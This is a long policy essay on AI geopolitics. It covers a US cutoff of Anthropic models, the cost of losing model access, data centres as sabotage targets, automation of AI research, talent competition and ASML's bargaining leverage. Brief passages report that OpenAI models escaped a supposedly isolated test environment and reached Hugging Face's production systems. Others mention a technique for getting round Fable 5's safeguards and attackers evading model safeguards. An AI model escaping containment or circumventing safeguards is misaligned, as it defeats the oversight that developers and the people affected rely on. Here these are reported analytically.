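The legal basis was new. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on exporting only the model's weights would have had little effect on ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would mainly have stopped the company's foreign researchers from working on the model, including some who might have fixed its safeguards.

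On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure regained access to the model. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for foreign partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick reports of ways round its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

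The order came into force just before a G7 summit in Evian, France. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, DW reports. President Macron said France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he also discussed with Amodei, Altman and other leaders a way to give "trusted partners" access despite the ban. Other politicians called for European models, many of them pointing to the French company Mistral. On 3 June, the European Commission had already published a plan to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reports that the Commission had not settled how to finance the plan's estimated cost of €422 billion.

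Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order responded to a security problem and was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The evidence supports him on intent, since Washington demanded nothing from its allies and Americans lost the models too. But a buyer has to plan for what a supplier's government can do, as well as what it intended. The exemptions of 26 June showed that Washington can restore access selectively, which would let it attach conditions next time.

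### Why a model cutoff works faster than a chip ban

A country that can no longer buy chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind gradually as other countries add newer ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, so a country that had been keeping pace would have about 30 per cent of its expected capacity after a year without deliveries. But if a country loses access to a model, all its work with that model stops the same day.

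How much that hurts depends on the substitute. Let V be the yearly value of the work that a country does with the withheld model, and f the fraction of that value it can still produce with its best fallback, such as an open-weight model. Then:

yearly loss = V × (1 − f)

Switching to the fallback also takes time. If it takes a month and the country can do none of this work in the meantime, the country loses a further V × f ÷ 12. The values in the table are illustrative.

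| Case | V | f | Yearly loss | Extra loss from a one-month switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 billion | 90% | $10 billion | $7.5 billion |
| AI becomes ten times as valuable | $1,000 billion | 90% | $100 billion | $75 billion |
| Open models cannot do the new work | $1,000 billion | 50% | $500 billion | $42 billion |
| Open models nearly catch up | $1,000 billion | 99% | $10 billion | $83 billion |

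More capable models make the threat of a cutoff stronger only if the fallback fails to keep up. If open models nearly catch up, the permanent loss is no bigger than at the start, even though AI is worth ten times as much. Most of the harm then comes from the month spent switching, and a country can avoid most of that by having the fallback running before the cutoff.

The June order is good evidence that a government can cut off access quickly, but weak evidence of how much harm this does. Customers had had access to Fable 5 for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it, although Woodward and Rogoyski mention businesses whose work stopped partway through a task. Those businesses could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. An order covering every leading American model would do far more damage. It would also be far more expensive for the American companies that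 earn a growing part of their revenue abroad.

Access to models is also a convenient reward or punishment because a government can restore it overnight, whereas it cannot take back chips that it has allowed companies to sell. But buyers who have seen one cutoff prepare for the next. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Russia revived its own system, and China and Europe built theirs, even though Europe is allied with the United States.

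An open-weight model is the cheapest protection of this kind, though it is some months behind the best closed models. A government cannot suddenly take away copies that people have already downloaded, but it can withdraw the legal right to use them, despite a claim by CEPA, a Washington think tank, that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. In July there were reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open models within days. Beijing could also keep its companies' next models closed. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep copies of the models they have lawfully obtained, along with the computers to run them.

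### Hedges against losing access

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running AI models domestically for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. By their figures, an installed accelerator costs $30,000 to $50,000, so $100 million buys 2,000 to 3,300 of them, enough for a modest public service but not for a whole economy. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, whereas a single training run for a leading model should cost over $1 billion by 2027.

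A country that runs models at home would still depend on American chip designers, but its chips would keep working after a cutoff, giving it years to respond rather than hours. Much defensive cybersecurity work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn, however, that attackers may have better models, because they can misuse closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts or get round the safeguards. A model run at home therefore protects a country's ordinary work better than it protects the country from a skilled attacker.

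**Contractual guarantees.** A contract with a model's owner offers little protection when the owner's government orders the cutoff. Customers had no contractual remedy in June because Anthropic was obeying the law, and even those who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access. A guarantee would have to come from the US government, perhaps as permanent trusted-partner status of the kind Macron wanted, and a future administration could still withdraw it. The US would also expect something in return, as it did from the UAE. The guarantee would be stronger if the country held a working copy of the model on its own soil, but the company would have to trust that country with its most valuable asset.

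Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Based on Epoch AI's figures, all countries other than the United States and China have a combined total of about a quarter as much computing power as the United States, and American companies own much of what those countries have. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes shared sovereignty among its four strategies for such countries.

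A pool could train better models than its members could alone, but it would have to decide whose work comes first during a shortage. The larger difficulty is keeping up with growth elsewhere. The EU plans to triple its data centre capacity over five to seven years, while the world's AI computing power has more than tripled each year. Better chips will raise the output of the same buildings, so this comparison understates the EU's growth, but its share could still shrink even if it meets its target. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller and more efficient models instead, and questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. Her advice is sensible for routine work, but risky if those few points decide whether a model can do research or break into a network.

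A domestically run service for essential work is the best value of the three options, because it is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's promise. It works better when combined with guarantees for the most demanding tasks.

### Data centres as military targets

An enemy can also cut off a data centre by attacking it. Cruzes explains that dense racks of accelerators produce more heat than air can remove, so operators cool them with liquid. Damage to the cooling plant or the electricity substation stops the chips even if the chips aren't hit. Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, during the war in Iran, probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of computing power, but could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

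In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability. If one state seemed close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack power plants or cooling systems with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from racing for dominance. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states make clear which steps they would take and in what order, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would not kill many civilians.

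Critics have focused on the difficulty of detecting dangerous training. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving customers. A government could strike too late, or strike a harmless project. If progress came mainly from better algorithms, there might be no unusual construction or electricity use to notice.

Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation, so a state can wait until it is certain it has been attacked, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, while the evidence is still ambiguous. Bombing American or Chinese territory would risk nuclear war, so a threat to do so might not be credible until the danger was obvious, which could be too late.

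Sabotage also mostly just delays the target. Developers keep copies of their models and can obtain and install new chips in roughly 6 to 12 months. Once a model is trained, its owner can run it at many sites, so an attacker would have to hit all of them. Secret interference avoids some of these problems, since a state that corrupts a training run doesn't need to admit it. It may also be getting easier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and a government project would presumably have better defences.

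The theory is more plausible as a reason for caution than as a stable balance. Leaders who know that a rival might sabotage their largest project have some reason to reassure the rival, but they also have reason to hide the project, spread it across several sites and finish it quickly.

Data centres in third countries complicate deterrence further. A state that would never attack a data centre in the United States might attack an American company's campus in the Gulf, especially if it expected a weaker American response. The host would suffer the damage even if it had no say in what the company was training there. A government negotiating over such a campus therefore has reason to ask for air defence as well as chips, and to prefer that the campus run inference for its own region rather than train a rival power's most advanced model.

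## Whether AI replaces the researchers and engineers that states compete for

A country with chips, electricity and access to models still needs people who can use them well. States compete for AI researchers, the engineers who design chips and tune the factories that make them, and the technicians who build and run plants. AI substitutes for a worker if better AI reduces demand for that worker, and complements the worker if it increases demand. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced clerks who did sums by hand but gave accountants more to do.

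A state gains leverage from its talent only while other states can't easily do without that talent. If AI replaces AI researchers, for instance, a state gains little by hiring them away from a rival or keeping them at home.

### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified tasks assigned by a person, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a member of its research staff. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the staff.

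eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, rather than how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend hours on something nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Agents also still need help. People stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

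Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

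Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. These records can leave out a conversation in which a person came up with an idea, so the index may overstate AI's contribution.

The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speed of research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it. That is hard to reconcile with the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers have reported. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a low-confidence guess that AI helps about as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast. People judge their own productivity poorly in surveys,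 a problem that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raises about an earlier Anthropic report. METR adds that research could speed up substantially well before AI automates all of it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the existing evidence as insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

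### What happened when AI chose its own approach

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a part of research that the companies still mostly leave to people. They used the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded its work on a scale of 1 to 6. One gave it a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

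The agents did the engineering with almost no help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' judgement was much worse. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five hours. A separate AI reviewer rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

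Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the same questions in their own way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed a repeat of one test in much the same way, but Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested newer models. They also don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving a measurable score, agents may need less judgement than this test demanded, and they have already beaten human experts at some tasks with measurable scores.

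The AI reviewers found many of the same flaws as the human authors. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents on their reviews, and good judgement might not stay scarce for long. But both papers were poor, so the test could not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. Models have quickly gone from weak to strong at other research skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models try to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later.

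### Why top researchers may gain before they lose

Many people in the field expect researchers who direct large numbers of agents to become more valuable until AI can also choose the problems. Suppose, for illustration, that a strong researcher's choice of project succeeds one time in five and an average researcher's one time in ten. Each can complete two projects a year alone, or direct ten a year if agents carry them out. With agents, the strong researcher's average lead would grow from one extra success every five years to one every year.

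| Who does what | Projects per researcher a year | Successes, average researcher | Successes, strong researcher | Extra successes from stronger judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agents carry out the projects | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI also picks projects, and 15% succeed | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| AI picks as well as the strong researcher | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

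In the lower two rows, the average researcher accepts the AI's choices. Strong judgement becomes five times as valuable when agents take over execution, then loses all its value when AI matches it.

The supply of chips limits how much agents can raise the value of a researcher's judgement. If a company has only enough chips for two projects per researcher, strong judgement still adds just 0.2 successes a year. A company with chips for 100 projects would need 50 researchers at first, but only 10 once agents did the execution. Each of the ten would matter much more, so a state could gain a great deal by attracting a few exceptional people, and lose a great deal if a rival hired them.

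Anthropic has described a future in which people still control direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review is already the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI learns to review code too, reviewers will lose their value before the people who choose the problems do.

High pay for AI researchers fits the rising half of the pattern. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and newspapers reported a package worth about $250 million over several years for one young researcher. If being first to automate research is worth enough, a company might pay that much for only two or three useful years, so these offers don't prove that the companies expect researchers to stay valuable.

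Teams have not obviously shrunk either. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000. Author counts are a crude measure of team size, however, because companies credit people differently, and DeepSeek's paper on R1 listed only about 200. These papers also predate the sharp rise in agents' work in 2026.

A better test would be to track capital's share of spending on AI research, the part that goes to things like chips instead of staff, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. If AI replaces researchers, this share should rise. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year, which may well exceed many of their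 salaries. But capital's share would also rise if companies trained larger models, so it would need to be considered alongside how researchers spend their time.

### Chip engineers and technicians

Chip designers work mostly with text and software, so AI affects them in much the same way as it affects AI researchers. If an AI agent cuts the work of verifying a chip design to a tenth, verification engineers have less to do, unless cheaper design leads companies to design many more chips.

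At present, AI seems to complement the engineers who tune factory processes more than it replaces them. In the Lam Research experiment, algorithms halved the cost of finding a recipe, but only when they took over the later, more routine part of the search after an experienced engineer had found roughly the right settings. Junior engineers learn by doing routine searches, so over a decade a factory that automates them may run out of people who can guide the algorithms.

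A single engineer can matter a great deal. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, moved to Samsung and then became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017. Within five years, SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips, though it also had thousands of other engineers and heavy state support. AI could reduce the value of such hires if it learned what they know, but much of their skill is tacit knowledge of a particular factory's machines.

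Technicians install and repair equipment and keep the power and cooling running. AI can guide a novice through an unfamiliar repair, which reduces the experience a technician needs, but someone still has to do the work by hand. Every extra chip factory or data centre that AI makes profitable needs technicians, so AI will probably raise demand for them until capable robots are plentiful.

The chip industry is already short of workers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, estimated in 2023 that the US industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030 and fail to fill about 67,000 of them. Roughly two in five of the unfilled jobs would be for technicians. The association was then lobbying for public money for training, so it had reason to choose a high estimate. But in the same year TSMC delayed production at its first Arizona factory, citing a lack of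 workers experienced in installing chipmaking equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. An Arizona union campaigned against their visas.

A country can usually train technicians at home in about two years, so a foreign state has little to gain by withholding them. A shortage of technicians still delays the factories that would replace a foreign supplier.

### Where top researchers train and work

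The best-known data on top AI researchers come from NeurIPS papers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures for authors at the 2019 and 2022 conferences, using the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. A later count used the same method on 600 papers from 2025.

| Share of researchers in the sample | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
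|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Working at a US institution | 59% | 42% | – |
| Working at a Chinese institution | 11% | 28% | – |

Chinese graduates have also become more likely to stay in China. In 2019, 37 per cent of the researchers with a first degree from China worked or studied at Chinese institutions. By 2025 nearly 70 per cent had stayed, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, which adds that nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities were Chinese.

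These counts probably understate the strength of American companies, which now publish much less about their best models. The sample includes a doctoral student with one accepted paper but not an OpenAI researcher who works on an unpublished training method.

Researchers who had already settled in the United States have mostly stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. About 2 per cent left the United States each year. But many were well established, and 40 now hold professorships. New graduates may be more willing to move. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student at the University of Texas said that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers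 around him return to China.

The average also leaves out what the ten did next. One of them, Yang Zhilin, studied at Carnegie Mellon University and later founded Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3. Two others took leadership roles at large Chinese technology companies. If a few people's judgement matters most, as in the example above, a headcount is a poor measure of the loss.

Stanford HAI reports that the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, measured as a 12-month rolling average. If these are monthly figures, even the peak came to only about 3,900 people a year, less than 2 per cent of the 220,520 already in the country. A slowdown would therefore take many years to shrink the total, but it would shrink the youngest group of researchers much sooner. The data exclude researchers in China, so they are of little use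 for judging the competition between the two countries.

### How states try to keep people in or out

American policy on foreign talent is inconsistent. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how visa restrictions from 2018 left Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees, and how several high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for applicants outside the country. The fee lasts one year unless extended. It matters little to a company that pays a researcher millions, but it is a serious obstacle for a university, or for a factory that wants to hire fifty process engineers.

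The October 2022 US chip controls also required American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. As a result, many of those working for Chinese chip companies had to leave their jobs.

China relies more on controlling travel. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. These measures may keep researchers in China, but they also give a Chinese researcher in California a reason not to return, since leaving again might be difficult.

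Taiwan uses criminal law to protect its chip technology. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees with stealing secrets of its 2-nanometre process, and sought 14 years in prison for one of them. He had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker from Japan, a friendly country. Taiwan also requires people who work on core technologies with government funding to get permission before travelling to China, and it investigates Chinese companies that secretly recruit its engineers. Courts can punish an engineer for copying files, but he keeps what he knows, and China's recruitment of former ASML engineers shows how valuable that knowledge can be.

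AI may make controls on people less effective even where know-how stays valuable. An agent that runs experiments leaves a written record of what it tried and why, including failures that a human researcher might not have written down. A company whose agents do most of the work therefore has more files for a thief to copy, and travel restrictions on its staff do not stop those files from leaving the country.

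### Who gains if researchers become replaceable

States with plenty of computing power and few researchers have the most to gain from AI that can replace researchers. Stanford HAI counts about 3,090 AI authors and inventors in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 220,520 in the United States. If AI could both choose good problems and carry out the work, the UAE could use its planned data centres for research that it doesn't have the people to do. The UAE would still need a model that capable, and the best ones will probably be American, at least at first. It would then depend less on foreign researchers and more on the company that owns the model and on the US government.

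Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors relative to their populations, about 110 for every 100,000 people, but little computing power compared with the United States. Automation would devalue the talent they have built up.

The same applies on a much larger scale to China, which trains half of the researchers in the 2025 conference sample but has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate. Its researchers can partly make up for its shortage of chips, but only until AI can do their work. As long as judgement stays scarce, China keeps some of its advantage, and so does any country that can attract Chinese researchers.

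Immigration policy matters more the longer research judgement stays scarce. A doctorate in the United States takes about five or six years, so a student who arrives in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031 or 2032. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds and the system can choose problems well, today's student visas will have almost no effect on AI research, while hiring an experienced researcher now would still help for a year or two. If the target slips into the mid-2030s, today's students will be among the people directing AI agents.

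A government loses little by admitting too many students, since people with doctorates in computer science can do other useful work. If it turns them away because it expects AI to replace them, it can't easily get them back if the forecast is wrong. The argument for admitting chip engineers and technicians depends less on these forecasts, because a country that wants new factories before 2030 needs people with experience building them, whether or not AI can do research by then.

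## Whether a country that holds a chokepoint can bargain with it

A country can keep its engineers and its irreplaceable machines and still get nothing for them in a negotiation. The Netherlands is the best test because ASML makes every EUV machine in the world and, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), 90 per cent of immersion DUV machines, the next most advanced kind. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has suggested that middle powers, meaning advanced economies other than the United States and China, follow an "ASML strategy" of occupying chokepoints. If the Netherlands can't bargain with its chokepoint, other middle powers probably can't bargain with theirs.

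Dylan, who used to lead policy work at AISI, studied the 2022 to 2024 negotiations in which Washington pressed the Dutch to stop ASML from selling immersion DUV machines to China. He interviewed senior former officials from both governments and concluded that ASML on its own gave the Dutch little leverage.

### The negotiations over ASML

The United States had already won a similar argument about EUV. According to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from Bocconi's Institute for European Policymaking, American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts in late 2018 and January 2019. The Dutch prime minister then agreed not to renew ASML's export licence, before the company had shipped any EUV machines to China.

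In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, and it needed other suppliers to follow. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have taken decades to replace the American machines on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

President Biden raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. The controls that followed classify machines by overlay, the error in aligning a new circuit pattern with the layer beneath it.

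| Date | Government | New licence requirement | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres, if bound for advanced chip production | Older models, including the NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Overlay above 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres | The same older models |
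| December 2024 | United States | Re-exports from third countries, under the foreign direct product rule | Machines already outside the Netherlands |

American export law normally covers a foreign product only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. In October 2023 Washington set that share at zero for the older machines, so a machine with any American part needed an American licence. The Dutch then required their own licences for the same machines, which ended the American requirement. The foreign direct product rule applies even to goods that contain no American parts.

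### How much the Dutch got

Some of this looks like successful bargaining. The Dutch had long complained that American etching and deposition machines were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV. The October 2022 controls addressed that complaint at the expense of American companies, above all Lam Research. A senior US official called the controls a "down payment" to show allies that America was making sacrifices too.

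The Dutch also got time for ASML to keep selling to China. After their controls took effect, they gave the company licences to continue shipping until January 2024. It reportedly sent China 37 DUV machines in October and November 2023. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

Dylan argues that this was mostly not leverage. The two governments had set the timetable in the January 2023 deal, and Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow China down. When American officials learned how much ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked licences for two of the best models in January 2024. One former US official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

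He also asked why Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One official described it as a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to impose. Some worried that allies would redesign their products to avoid American parts, but the main reason was the Biden administration's commitment to working with allies rather than coercing them. No former US official mentioned a risk of Dutch retaliation.

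This evidence is thin. The post rests on a few weeks of research into a single case, doesn't give the number of people interviewed, and previews a longer paper that does not seem to have come out yet. Former officials may also prefer to remember acting out of generosity to an ally rather than fear of one. And the Dutch were trying to keep a market in China and never threatened to withhold EUV machines from American customers, so we can't learn from this case what would happen if a government did.

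The delay was also worth a lot of money. China still accounted for 70 per cent of ASML's immersion DUV sales in 2024, two years after the American campaign began. In April 2026 CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* objected that the company was still selling equipment to Chinese customers and servicing their machines. The continued sales and servicing might reflect quiet Dutch resistance or, equally, a lack of American effort. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the US export control office has cut back contact with foreign governments and lost many of its experienced negotiators.

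Some analysts argue that Europe has leverage because Washington needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography machines out of China. Tech Policy Press replies in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* that export control is a national power under EU law, so Washington can deal with member states one at a time.

### Three conditions for real leverage

The Dutch could not easily threaten Washington because ASML depends on the United States. ASML uses an American light source and American patents. Its largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut, and its California subsidiary HMI develops the tools that find defects in EUV-printed wafers. The machines also run on chips that American companies designed with American software. If the Dutch stopped delivering EUV machines, Washington could cut off the American parts, and both sides would lose the machines.

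The United States could also retaliate in fields unrelated to chips, such as finance or defence. For example, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that last December the US brought food safety standards into talks with Britain about a technology agreement.

Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if:

- it controls an asset that the leading powers cannot easily replace;
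- the leading power would lose more than the middle power if it lost access to the asset;
- the middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same field or in others, for long enough to matter.

The formula for leverage includes the buyer's loss, and these conditions add the holder's. The Netherlands would find that loss much harder to bear than the United States would. The American economy is roughly 25 times the size of the Dutch one, so the same loss in dollars would be about 25 times as large a share of the Dutch economy.

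China comes closer to meeting all three conditions. Its tighter controls on rare earths in 2025 led to a one-year truce with Washington. War on the Rocks argues that America's hold over chips is deeper and would last longer than China's over rare earths, but China got relief without having to win a long contest. It has a very large economy and does not rely on the United States for its defence, so it could bear the consequences of carrying out its threat.

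### What stays scarce when intelligence is cheap

Leicht thinks middle powers should look for positions that AI makes more valuable. When one input to production becomes abundant, the inputs that are still scarce limit output. If AI can design a thousand promising drugs in a week, the world will be short of clinical trials and drug factories.

Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* divides these scarce positions into two groups. Upstream positions supply what is needed to build AI, such as ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips. Downstream positions turn AI's ideas into products, and Leicht suggests that Germany, Italy and Japan could use their manufacturing skills here, and India its biotechnology plants.

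A downstream position in manufacturing is harder to copy when the factories are closely tied to the AI. In Leicht's example, a flexible factory tests an AI-generated method for making a robot part, and sensor data from the test is used to improve the model's next proposal. He expects factories that can do this to be almost as hard to build as the models. He therefore wants governments to screen foreign takeovers of manufacturers, because investors who understand AI could buy these firms cheaply today. He also wants governments to modernise their countries' plants, because otherwise American companies may find it easier to build new ones at home.

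Military competition could make these positions more valuable. In January 2025 Leicht compared AI to a multiplier on a country's industrial output. If AI triples what a factory can produce, an ally with many factories adds three times as much to America's strength. If America were only just ahead of China, it would have good reason to share its models with such an ally.

The strongest objection is that AI would also help the United States build its own factories. Leicht replies that comparative advantage would still apply, so a country busy with the most valuable work would gain by leaving the rest to its allies. But this protects only an ally's sales, because a customer who could make the product at home and buys it abroad only because it is a little cheaper has no reason to fear a cutoff. Downstream positions therefore provide leverage only for as long as it takes to build new factories,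 probably a few years. Leicht accepts that none of these advantages is permanent.

Leicht and Ball (2026) argue more broadly in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers were never going to win the race to build frontier AI, but can still lead in adapting it to their economies and governments. They leave the hardest questions open, including what arrangements could guarantee access to foreign models and where a given country could find a bottleneck valuable enough to support its economy.

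One proposal is to trade computing power for access to AI models. A country would host a large data centre for an American AI company, which would promise to offer its models in that country on the same terms as in the United States. Leicht thinks a country could get such a deal if it could build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years. If Washington later restricted exports of the models, the company would have a reason to lobby for an exemption, since it would not want to lose the data centre.

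This approach relies on offering something instead of threatening to take something away. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* gives the United Arab Emirates, which offered money and energy, as its example of a middle power that bargained seriously over AI. The UAE helped persuade the Trump administration to abandon the rule that would have limited Emirati chip imports. The arrangement is weakest when a country needs it most because, as Leicht concedes, a promise of equal commercial terms does not cover models that Washington considers too dangerous for the open market.

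### An allied model for $500 billion

If the US will not guarantee access, middle powers could build a leading model together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposed a partnership of this kind. Just after the June directive that cut off Anthropic's Fable 5, Leicht (2026) estimated in *The Moonshot* that such a project would cost about $500 billion over four years, but warned that his figures were rough guesses.

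| Item | Cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
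| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely members, because Britain, Japan and South Korea value their ties with Washington too highly to join. Spread over four years, the project would cost roughly 0.5% of the three members' combined output each year. That is small compared with American spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that five American companies plan to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. But Leicht argues that the project would need far less computing power to serve customers.

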